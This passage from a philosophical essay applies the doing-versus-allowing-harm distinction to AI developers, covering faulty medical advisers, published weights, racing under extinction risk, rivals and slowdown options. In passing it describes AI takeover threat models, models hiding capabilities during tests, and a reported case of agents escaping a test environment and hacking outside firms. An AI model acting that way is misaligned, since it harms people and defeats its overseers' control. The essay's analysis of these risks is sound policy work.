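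None of these views gives much of a defense to a developer that hosts its own model. An adviser that is not an agent can't interrupt the causal chain any more than the boulder can. If the adviser is an agent, the developer trained it, supervises it and can switch it off at any moment, and an employer does not escape responsibility just because an employee gave the fatal advice. The defense would work only if the adviser were an agent with a will independent of the developer's, which would be an odd claim for a company to make about a product it sells by subscription.

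Talbot, Jenkins and Purves find it hard to see how building a machine to kill someone is less wrong than killing that person yourself, but they have in mind a programmer who wants the person dead. Woollard notes that it is unclear whether they would say the same about someone who failed to program a machine not to kill. A developer whose adviser makes mistakes is closer to this second case.

Woollard thinks there may be no fact yet about who does what a driverless car does. We may need to settle this by convention, as we did with ordinary cars, but not every convention would be acceptable. Suppose a driverless car is rushing a passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped ahead. If the car stops, the passenger will die. Woollard thinks it plainly has to stop, and that the simplest explanation is that the pedestrian has the usual protection against being harmed. We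 should not adopt a convention on which nobody does harm when the car drives on. A convention on which nobody does harm when a machine recommends a fatal dose would be unattractive for the same reason, since the person who takes the dose is just as human as if a doctor had recommended it.

Woollard's account also weakens a second defence, that a chatbot merely failed to rescue someone already in danger. Geoff Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. An empty driverless car could save the crowd by knocking the motorcycle aside, which would kill the rider. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require this. Woollard disagrees, arguing that people need permission to allow harm because their bodies are their own, and an empty car has no such claim to its body. The requirement also places little burden on the programmers, who have to make the car respond to a skidding motorcycle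 in some way anyway.

OpenAI likewise has to decide how ChatGPT responds when a user talks about suicide. A stranger on a bus might reasonably object that spending the night talking someone out of suicide is too much to ask. A company cannot make that objection for a chatbot that will be in the conversation anyway. The company could still object that the safer response was technically difficult or would have made the system worse in other conversations, and Woollard allows both kinds of objection.

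### When the weights are already public

The discussion so far has assumed that the model runs on the developer's own machines. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run a copy. If the medical adviser had been released this way, the developer could shut down its own servers and a copy on a clinic's computer in another country could still give a fatal answer.

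The developer's inaction is now much more like allowing harm. In Foot's terms, it forbears to prevent what other people's computers are doing, if it can prevent it at all. On Woollard's test, the only relevant fact about its present behaviour is that it isn't intervening, which is a background condition. But publishing the weights was a positive act. If a clinic runs the adviser exactly as published and a patient dies of an error that was in it from the start, the causal chain leads back to the release, as it would to the factory that built a faulty car. If somebody has removed the safeguards to make nerve gas, far more of the chain consists of that person's choices.

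A developer's past actions may still be causing harm. Philosophers call the developer's failure to step in now "letting yourself do harm".

### Poisoner

The philosopher Jason Hanna devised the standard case. This morning you put poison in a teapot that someone drinks from every afternoon, and they will die unless you warn them now. Keeping quiet would allow this morning's act to become a killing, though it would not itself be one.

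Hanna varies the case in two ways. In the first, you can either warn your victim or save five strangers from drowning. It seems you must give the warning, even though you should normally save five people rather than one. This suggests that letting yourself do harm is worse than allowing harm. In the second, five people are about to drink from the pot, and you can reach them only by driving along a narrow mountain path where an innocent person is lying unconscious. You may not drive over that person. But if letting yourself kill were as bad as killing, you ought to drive on, because you would be choosing between killing one person and killing five.

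Ingmar Persson doubts that anyone can justify both verdicts. The first requires you to care more about your own victims than about other people's, which he thinks has an air of "repulsive moral self-indulgence". To explain the second, we have to give special importance to what you do now, and he finds it mysterious that the present should matter so much. Persson at first presented the problem as a paradox, in which the same omission is permissible because it allows harm and impermissible because it does harm. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consider this framing unfortunate, since most deontologists claim only that doing harm is harder to justify than *merely* allowing it. They think Persson's deeper questions remain after this correction.

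Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change* (2021), tries to answer them by classifying letting yourself do harm as a special case of allowing harm. If you put poison in the teapot, you have already wronged your victim by exposing them to a risk of death, and people have special obligations to those they have wronged. These obligations take priority over rescuing strangers, but they do not permit killing anyone. This account gives the right verdict in both versions of the case, and it makes concern for your own victims look less like self-indulgence and more like meeting an obligation.

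Unruh is mainly interested in causal chains that last for decades, such as those from today's emissions to diseases in the next century. These leave many chances to intervene between the act and the harm. Unruh thinks that institutions, including companies, can let themselves do harm in this way even after all their staff have changed. A city council that once bought cheap, faulty switches for its railway and now declines to replace them lets itself do harm, while a pressure group that had no part in the purchase and doesn't campaign for new switches at most allows it. On this view, a new chief executive could not disown an AI company's old releases.

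It also would not be enough for the company to say that it had been careful. If somebody else had mislabelled the arsenic as sugar, you would still have to hurry back to the teapot once you found out. Unruh thinks you would be permitted, and perhaps required, to go back even if you were only 75 per cent sure you had put arsenic in it. If that is right, a developer with good evidence that an old model is killing people should not wait for a court to decide whether it is.

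### What a developer owes the people its past release is hurting

Suppose the developer has only one team of engineers, who could either trace and warn the clinics that run the faulty adviser or build a new tool that would save a larger number of strangers. By the reasoning in Poisoner, they should warn the clinics first. How far this priority extends is unclear. Hanna's verdict concerns one victim and five strangers, and few people would insist on it if there were a million strangers.

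A repair can create a new threat. In Hanna's case Two Buttons, you have endangered five people and have just pressed a button that will save them but kill someone else. A second button would undo the first. Hanna supposes that deontologists would have to press the second button, since pressing the first was wrong. Unruh replies that the five are now safe and that you may not endanger them again. A developer would face this choice if it had sent out an update that corrected a fatal error for five patients but introduced a new one for a sixth, and then had to decide whether to roll it back. The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not settle the choice, because the developer lets itself do harm either way.

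Unruh adds a third button, which you could press beforehand to make sure that the second will not work. If we ought to reverse our wrong decisions when we can, it seems that we also ought not to give up the means to do so. Publishing a model's weights is much like pressing the third button. A developer that hosts its model can shut it down soon after discovering a fatal error. This is a serious moral reason to host a dangerous model rather than publish its weights, though there may be other reasons to publish them.

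Poisoner also bears on the ten people in Halt whose clinic had closed. If the developer wronged them by telling people that they no longer needed doctors, then withdrawing the adviser lets them die from that earlier wrong, and they have a stronger claim to the developer's help than the other 30. But the developer could keep the adviser running for their sake only by continuing to kill other people through the adviser's errors. As in the mountain path case, it may not do this. It should pay for doctors for the ten instead, if it has the time and money.

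A developer might also want to build a stronger model to repair the damage its old one is doing. Its obligation to the old model's victims gives it a reason to hurry, but does not entitle it to harm anyone in the process.

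## Does racing ahead do harm if catastrophe is uncertain and rivals race too?

In the invented case, Race will probably kill nobody, but it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. A developer that chooses Race can therefore say that it harms no one unless the catastrophe happens, and that if it held back, a rival would take the same risk.

### A poison that might have failed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who adds small amounts of poison to a victim's meals. The poison has a 20 per cent chance of not killing, but the victim dies, and the poisoner has plainly killed them. Someone who is the only person able to water a plant, and doesn't, makes its death certain but merely allows it. So whether someone caused a death or allowed it doesn't depend on how likely the death was. If the replacement does kill everyone, the low odds beforehand will not mean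 that the developer merely allowed it.

One complication is that the AI in most catastrophe scenarios acts against its developer's wishes. The usual reasoning, which the mathematician Olle Häggström sets out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), is that people can build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to seize power. Almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, and almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Unless developers make sure that such a machine shares human values, it may pursue other goals at our expense.

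Unlike the medical adviser, an AI that seized power would seem to have a will independent of its developer's, so by Woollard's remark about independent wills, the developer might not have done harm. Parents are not killers when their grown-up child commits murder. But parents don't choose their child's goals through training, and they don't raise a child they believe is quite likely to kill everybody. A developer whose training produced the AI's goals, and who launched it knowing those goals might be murderous, is much closer to the harm, like someone who breeds an attack dog, cannot tell whether it will obey, and lets it out in a playground.

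### Is it wrong to expose people to a risk that comes to nothing?

Suppose the catastrophe never happens. Häggström recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and concluded that this was very unlikely, but added that further work on the subject was "highly desirable". The project tested a bomb in July 1945 anyway, and we now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. Did the people in charge do anything to everyone else by taking what they thought was a small risk?

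The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argues that exposing people to a risk does not in itself harm them. That seems right about the risk in 1945 that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody lost anything because of that risk, and it existed only because the physicists did not know enough. It would be strange to count a gap in their knowledge as a harm to a farmer in Peru.

David McCarthy holds that people nevertheless have a right not to have others impose risks of harm on them. John Oberdiek also defends such a right. He argues that imposing a risk takes away safe options, much as laying traps on a path makes the people who use it less free, even if none of them ever steps in one. An AI that might kill everyone would be an extreme case, since it would leave nobody a safe option. Oberdiek's explanation is less convincing for the bomb test, where the danger turned out not to exist.

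McCarthy and Oberdiek can accept Perry's claim about harm and still hold that imposing risk is wrong. A stranger who secretly reads your diary and never tells anyone may leave you no worse off, but you had a right that they not read it. Similarly, if a developer risks people's lives and no catastrophe follows, it may, in Thomson's terms, have infringed their rights without harming them.

Häggström observes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and he cites the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo that led to the First World War. If people had a strict right not to be exposed to such risks, we would all have to stay indoors, a conclusion MacAskill and Mogensen think deontologists must avoid. The right must therefore either apply only above some threshold of risk or give way easily when the risk is small and the reason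 for taking it is good. Most of us accept ordinary driving on these terms but object to drunk driving, even when the driver hits no one.

International law offers some support for acting before anyone knows how large a risk is. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when the damage may be irreversible. They combine it with the human right to life and conclude that states must regulate AI, even though the probability of extinction is disputed. Lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, and the argument covers only governments' duties. But it would be odd if governments had a duty to protect people from a risk that companies were morally free to impose.

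### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström's paper, written in August 2025 when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, opens with a hypothetical taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you would refuse.

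Häggström lists three ways in which releasing a powerful AI differs from the taxi driver's jump. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster, the stakes are vastly higher, and the driver asks first, whereas OpenAI's Sam Altman does not. Häggström thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

The difference in stakes doesn't clearly support that conclusion. More people are in danger, but more people also stand to gain, and some would gain much more than five minutes. In the invented case, moving to the replacement saves the 40 people who would die under Halt and the 100 who would die under Continue. The taxi case shows that a trivial benefit can't justify a small chance of death, but it doesn't settle whether a large benefit could, such as getting a passenger who is having a heart attack to a hospital across the canal.

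Häggström's argument about ignorance is stronger. A developer that does not know the odds of catastrophe cannot treat them as low, and he argues that the companies' own safety tests do not show that they are. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet in use, and a model clever enough to be dangerous may also be clever enough to hide what it can do during the test. He concludes that the burden of proof is on developers, who must show that the risk is small before they release a model.

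He also asks how large a risk would be acceptable, and tries one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000,

which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". The 1 in 10,000 chance in the invented case comes to 800,000 by the same method. But Häggström does not claim that the sum settles the matter. It multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss, and decision theorists have argued for a long time about whether this is a sound way to choose. If one counts the people who might live in the future, the results become enormous. Using an estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people, a one-in-a-million risk costs 10 billion expected lives. Häggström considers this a detour, since an AI that might kill us and our families within a few years is bad enough already.

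### Who could give permission?

The taxi driver needs the passengers' consent to attempt the jump, but they can consent only to the risk to themselves. If a failed jump would also crush someone rowing on the canal, the passengers' consent would not make the jump all right. Likewise, a company's customers can accept risks to themselves by agreeing to its terms of service, but they can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of everybody else.

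Häggström's first thought is that Altman needs his informed consent to risk his life. But he sees a difficulty in applying this medical idea to a whole society. If every person had a veto, any project that affected many people would stop, including much of the technology that has made people richer. Without a veto, people cannot opt out, so he follows the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in doubting that "informed consent" is the right term. He instead asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he thinks we have had nothing like that.

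A patient who agrees to an operation waives their right against the surgeon, but a 51 per cent vote to accept a risk does not waive the rights of the other 49 per cent. Still, we let elected governments set speed limits without asking each pedestrian to approve them. An election could likewise make it reasonable to impose a risk on people who voted against it, provided that the risk is one a majority may impose at all. Few people would say that a majority may impose a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone.

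### Risks accumulate across releases

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction we would accept in return for continued AI development, and put his own at 2 per cent. He reasoned that AI might save humanity from the many other dangers it faces. Häggström declines to give his own figure, but warns against applying such a number to each new model. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, and for every new version of Claude and Gemini.

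If each release carries an independent 2 per cent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls below half at the 35th release, from 50.3 to 49.3 per cent. At the invented case's risk of 1 in 10,000 per release, it would take 6,932 releases to fall below half.

These figures depend on the risks being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 2 per cent chance that all AI models of a certain kind are deadly, and a 98 per cent chance that none is. Surviving the first release would then show that the others were safe, and the total risk would stay at 2 per cent. The real risks are probably partly correlated. Each uneventful release is some evidence that developers know what they are doing, but weak evidence about the next model if that model is much more capable.

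Accumulated risk is also a problem for the view that people have a right only against risks above a threshold. Suppose that five companies share the 35 releases equally and that any risk up to 2 per cent infringes nobody's right. Each company imposes a total risk of about 13 per cent, and together they make catastrophe more likely than not, yet no release infringes a right. A threshold makes sense only if it applies to a developer's conduct as a whole, and probably to what other developers do as well. A developer choosing Race should ask what it will do after the replacement, because a company that races once will usually have the same reasons to race again.

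### What developers themselves expect

Developers' published estimates are far higher than one in a million. Häggström cites a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining Anthropic to work on the character of its model, Claude. He wrote that the technology has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that his new employer might cause this.

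In September 2026 the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, a colleague, wrote that people at AI developers tend to be more worried the more senior they are. CBS News covered the remarks nationally in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). But Hubinger considers the current risks low and is worried about a future without proper safeguards, as Maxwell (2026) notes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's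 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*.

These are personal judgements that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions. They also cover everything all developers might do over several years. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over 50 independent releases would be about 0.2 per cent for each, which is still 20 times the figure in the invented case.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the worrying systems are a narrow class of agents that companies equip with hacking tools and leave running for days with few safety checks. He also thinks companies could stop developing these with almost no loss of revenue. If he is right, Race may never have endangered humanity. But the developers' beliefs would still matter. Somebody who fires a gun into a house, thinking there is a one in ten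 chance that a family is home, acts terribly even if the house is empty.

### Franz and Hans, Sassan and Baxter

A developer might accept all this but reply that the danger will exist whatever it does. On one account of the distinction between doing and allowing, this reply would succeed, because you do harm only if the harm would not have happened in your absence. If a rival would have built the same deadly AI, the developer would merely have allowed everyone to die.

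In a counterexample from Frances Howard-Snyder, an SS officer named Franz tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have tortured the victim in the same way at the same time. Franz clearly killed the victim, and Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness to take his place does not make Franz's conduct any less wrong.

Howard-Snyder uses another case to challenge Jonathan Bennett's account. Bennett thought, roughly, that an agent does harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would not have led to it. In the case, an assassin named Sassan is about to shoot Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, watches from across the street. If Sassan hesitates, Baxter will shoot Victor. Sassan could shoot Baxter instead, but he shoots Victor. Almost anything else he might have done would also have ended in Victor's death, so Bennett's account seems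 to imply that Sassan merely let Victor die, even though Sassan's bullet killed him.

Bennett replied that Sassan at least made Victor die at that moment rather than slightly later. But Sassan would still seem to be a killer even if Baxter would have fired at the same instant.

On Woollard's account, this is because a chain of positive facts runs from Sassan's finger to Victor's death, and Baxter is not part of it. Similarly, if a developer's AI kills everyone, the chain runs back to that developer's training and launch of the AI, and does not include a rival's half-finished model. Whether the developer did harm depends on what happened, not on what someone else would have done.

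Bennett's point about timing applies here because AI companies do not finish at the same time. If racing brought a catastrophe forward by six months, 8 billion people would each lose half a year of life, or 4 billion years in total, even if a rival would eventually have killed them all.

### The risk a developer adds

Rivals can still affect whether an act is justified. To see how, it helps to separate some figures that people often lump together as "the risk" of racing. The figures below are invented.

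| Chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone | If the developer stays out | If the developer races |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by the developer's own AI | 0% | 6% |
| Caused by a rival's AI | 20% | 12% |
| Total | 20% | 18% |

By racing, this developer lowers the total risk by 2 percentage points, perhaps because it sometimes wins and is more careful than its rivals. A consequentialist who considers only survival would tell it to race. But racing also raises the developer's own chance of killing everyone from zero to 6 per cent, and a constraint against doing harm applies to that chance. With less favourable numbers, racing could raise the total risk too, and the developer would then have no reduction in total risk to weigh against its own 6 per cent.

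A standard deontologist holds that you may not kill one innocent person to stop somebody else from killing two. It seems to follow that the developer may not take a 6 per cent chance of killing everyone to prevent an 8 per cent chance that its rivals will. An important difference is that racing does not sacrifice some people's safety for the sake of others. The person trapped on the road in Rescue II was safe until the jeep came, and would have died so that others could be saved. In the table, the developer endangers the same people its rivals already endanger, and each of them has a better chance of living if it races.

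For that reason, racing on these figures is more like performing a risky operation than like driving over somebody. Bostrom compared humanity to a heart patient considering surgery. But we would not excuse a surgeon who operated on a conscious patient without asking because the odds were slightly better that way. Quinn's argument that your body is yours only if you have a say over it applies even when an intervention would benefit you. We let surgeons go ahead when there is no time to ask, as when a patient arrives unconscious, but humanity can be asked, even though it is hard to get an answer.

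### Carlsmith and Samin on whether to drop out

Carlsmith does not think that cures or economic growth currently justify building superintelligence. He thinks this probably holds even for an entirely selfish person, since waiting a few years for better safety research would improve their own prospects. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway. He also says that no private company should be in a position to impose a risk of catastrophe on every living person, and that a wiser world would not allow Anthropic or its competitors to proceed.

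Yet Carlsmith denies that Anthropic should shut down on its own. He argues that if one careful company leaves, the others will carry on, and the world will lose what that company might have done from the front of the field, such as researching safety on the most advanced models, publishing evidence of dangerous behaviour, and supporting regulation.

Carlsmith considers an objection based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects. The objection is that perhaps Anthropic should stop, because that is the policy it wants every developer to follow. He answers that some other developers have said things that suggest they will continue whatever anyone else does, and that a policy of stopping together gives Anthropic little reason to stop if the others would not take part. He still thinks Anthropic has to watch how much risk its own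 work adds, and that there may come a time when it should drop out and turn to advocacy or publishing safety research.

Much of this reasoning is about consequences. Carlsmith recognises that an act with good consequences may still be impermissible, but on that point he mainly reports a strong intuition that some safety researchers are right to work at AI companies. This is easier to accept than the claim that the companies are right to race, because a researcher who joins a reckless company to make it safer is not the one racing.

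The campaigner Mikhail Samin, in his posts on the forum LessWrong (*Mikhail Samin's Shortform*), urged Anthropic's employees not to do work that makes AI more capable, arguing that the company's part in the race makes everyone die "sooner and with a higher probability". This claim concerns the total in the table, and Carlsmith would dispute it.

A commenter in Samin's thread gave an argument that does not depend on the total. Suppose an assassin is going to kill two people and offers to spare one if you kill the other. If you do it, you are still a murderer. The commenter argued that building an "extinction-machine" is likewise wrong, even if you are slightly more likely than your rivals to pull back in time, and saw no principle that would let Anthropic build one but forbid everyone else to. If the presence of other racers justified an exception, every racer could claim it, and the rule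 would stop no one in a race, which is the only situation where it matters.

Another commenter replied that ordinary morality has many exceptions. For example, it lets us impose risks on people who consent and fight back against aggressors. He proposed another exception that would let you create some new risk of a terrible outcome if that outcome may well happen anyway and your action would make it less likely overall, even after allowing for your own bias and overconfidence.

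The first commenter defended the rule by saying that people who obey it get better results, because we are bad at predicting the consequences of our actions. But if that is the reason for the rule, a good enough argument that racing will save lives is an argument for breaking it. Foot and Quinn give the rule a firmer basis, because on their view a person's right not to be killed does not depend on whether respecting it is best for people in general.

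The assassin example is also less decisive than it looks. One of the two people will die whatever you do, so killing that person saves the other and takes nothing from the victim that they would have kept. Many people who would never drive over the man in Rescue II are unsure about killing here. They are more willing if the victim begs you to go ahead, and less willing if the victim tells you to keep away.

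to depend on the same thing, namely what the people at risk would say.

Samin's commenters disagreed about that too. One expected worldwide riots if people understood that companies were taking a double-digit percentage risk with their lives, and doubted that "our relative contribution was low" would calm anyone. Another pointed out that nuclear weapons also endanger everyone and did not cause such riots. Neither comment is strong evidence of what people would accept. A third suggestion was that a developer might come closer to having consent if it loudly announced what it was building and asked the public to shut down the whole industry. This would be more honest than racing quietly, but a government that fails to act on the request has not consented.

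### Would a worse developer win?

The best case for racing is that a more reckless company will otherwise build human-level AI first. A commenter in Samin's thread suggested that the chance of doom might be 15 per cent if Anthropic builds it and 30 per cent if another company does. Samin's side replied that this comparison works only if Anthropic finishes first and the others then don't build their own.

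A simple calculation shows how much depends on that reply. Suppose that the careful developer wins, but a rival later builds an AI anyway, with the same 30 per cent risk as before. The chance of surviving both is 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5 per cent, so the total risk is 40.5 per cent, which is worse than if the careful developer had stayed out. Let *s* be the chance that winning stops the others. Winning lowers the risk only if

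0.15*s* + 0.405(1 − *s*) < 0.30,

which requires *s* to be above about 41 per cent. Now suppose that *s* is 50 per cent and that the careful developer has a one in three chance of winning. Entering the race lowers the total from 30 per cent to 29.25. If its entry also makes the rivals hurry, so that their risk rises from 30 to 32 per cent, the gain disappears and racing makes things worse. The model leaves out some possible benefits, such as a safe first AI that helps to make later ones safe. It also leaves out the chance that a worse company would use a working AI to dominate people without killing them.

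History gives some reason to doubt developers who think they are more careful than their rivals. Häggström describes how DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI then began out of distrust of OpenAI. They can't all have been safer than the rest, and their distrust led to four companies being in the race. William Saunders notes that members of the Manhattan Project also had plausible arguments for creating a lesser horror to prevent a greater one. *Principles for the AGI Race*, by Saunders, recommends principles that would help a developer notice if its belief that it must race is a "hubristic self-delusion".

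The rivals may also be less inevitable than Hans. One commenter called Anthropic only a "middleman" between investors and researchers, whose money and work would go through other companies if it closed. In a separate exchange, another commenter guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all stopped, advanced AI might arrive 5 to 10 years later, because everyone else was following their lead, pursuing dead ends or not seriously trying. Smaller rivals may have become less dependent on the leaders since then. But unlike Hans and Franz, AI companies copy each other's breakthroughs, so a developer that races to beat its rivals may be helping to create them. According to openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that company heads would like the race defused but wrongly believe that nothing can do it. Krueger thinks that control over computer chips could.

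A developer that relies on the worse-actor argument has to keep checking whether it is still true. If its rivals became as careful as it is, so that every company's AI carried a 15 per cent risk, the developer would be risking everyone's lives without making anyone safer. The total risk would stay at 15 per cent if it won and stopped the others, and would rise to almost 28 per cent if it won without stopping them.

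## Is there an option that harms no one?

The invented case gave the developer three options and ruled out all others. Real companies have more options, and a single overlooked one that violates no constraint would end the conflict. If the driver in Rescue II knew of a second road to the shore, nobody would need to discuss the rights of the person trapped on the first road.

At least four candidates are missing from Halt, Continue and Race.

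| Option | Who could still come to harm | Can one developer do it alone? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair: keep the service, fix it and build nothing stronger | Users hurt by the remaining errors | Yes | Its place at the front of the field |
| Staged withdrawal, with notice and substitutes | Users hurt by errors during the notice period, or left without a good substitute | Yes | Revenue, and the price of the substitutes |
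| Conditional promise to stop if others do | Everyone, until the others accept | It can make the promise but can't make the others accept | Little, until they accept |
| Binding slowdown for all developers | People who would have gained from faster progress, and everyone if the slower race still ends badly | No | Delay for the whole industry |

### Repairing the service

Suppose the deaths in the invented case fall evenly over a year, and after three months the engineers can remove four-fifths of the fatal errors. The adviser then kills 25 people while they work and 15 in the remaining nine months, for a total of 40. Halt also leads to 40 deaths, but the developer would only be allowing those, so a constraint against doing harm favours Halt.

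The developer can do better by immediately switching off the most dangerous functions. Suppose 90 of the 100 fatal errors concern drug doses, and 10 of the 40 patients who depend on the adviser need it for doses. If the adviser stops answering questions about doses today, 10 people will die from its other errors and 10 from losing its help. That is half the number who die under Halt, and it avoids the 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction under Race. But the adviser's errors still kill 10 people, so Repair is better than Continue but still violates the constraint.

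Developers have taken steps in this direction without waiting for anyone's consent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

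Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is almost half of that lead. However, Anthropic did not pause its smaller research projects, and Amodei expects these to recover part of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Training is due to start in January unless the company is dissatisfied with its progress on safety, so this is a slower version of Race, though it does show that a developer can stop for a while by itself.

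A developer that stopped for good would lose more, including the influence that Carlsmith thinks a careful company has at the front of the field. But that influence matters because it may prevent other companies from doing harm, so giving it up would at most allow them to do it.

### Withdrawing in stages

Notice gives people time to find other help, but the adviser keeps making fatal errors in the meantime. If it runs unchanged for six months, it kills about 50 people. Immediate withdrawal leads to 40 deaths over the whole year, so six months' notice would result in more deaths even if it prevented all 40.

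The developer should therefore give some functions more notice than others. It could stop advising patients on doses today but continue its tablet reminders for another six months, while it pays for the closed clinic to reopen. A slow withdrawal makes more sense for a companion chatbot that does little damage while it runs but has some users who depend on it.

A substitute may be worse than what it replaces. If patients move to a rival's adviser that makes twice as many mistakes, more of them may die, though the first developer will not have killed them. The first developer would be more directly involved in the harm if it had recommended the rival without checking its adviser.

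### Promising to stop if others stop

Anthropic was once committed to pausing regardless of what its rivals did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the early versions, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

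Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests were ambiguous. Its models knew too much biology for the company to argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The American government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. And a company acting alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards stronger models would need. The post cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

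The policy also includes an argument about rivals, similar to Carlsmith's, that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

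The fact that some safeguards are impossible is a weak reason to drop a commitment to pause. A rule that you must stop the car if the brakes fail still applies when no garage can fix them. The argument about rivals is better because it explains why stopping might do no good, but Anthropic itself wrote that the situation this argument describes had "not yet arisen". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up the race and the faster race encourages companies to loosen them further. If this is right, a company that drops its commitment because others may not stop gives them the same excuse.

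Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic replies in effect that it had always called the policy a living document. A promise that a company may rewrite at any time binds it rather loosely, but someone who took a job there because of the old wording could still reasonably complain. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It used that freedom in the November delay, but the freedom is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

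Under the new policy, Anthropic will try to follow its own recommendations for the industry where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These conditional commitments concern safety standards rather than stopping development altogether, but a promise to stop could have the same form.

Whether such a promise would work depends on what the companies want. Suppose that each of two companies gives the possible outcomes these invented scores:

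| | The other stops | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This company stops | 3 | 0 |
| This company races | 4 | 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma that Carlsmith considers, and a company with these preferences would accept the other's offer and cheat. Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner is afraid of its own AI or would have to pay a heavy fine. Let *p* be the chance that the other company stops. Stopping is better if

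3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above one half. Fear or fines can therefore remove the temptation to cheat, but each company also needs enough confidence in the other. Inspection can supply it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

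But a developer that promises to stop when its rivals do, and keeps training stronger models until they accept, has still chosen Race.

### A slowdown that binds everyone

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Senior executives were among the signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the request but pointed out that the signatories were asking for preparation, not for a slowdown now (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). If the request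 succeeds, governments will have the means to slow development but will still have to decide when to use them.

Amodei went further in September and argued that companies must slow down. His plan had three steps. The first was to use outside evaluators, and it was the only step a single company could take alone. The second was coordination among companies in democracies, part of which he said would need government support for legal reasons. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

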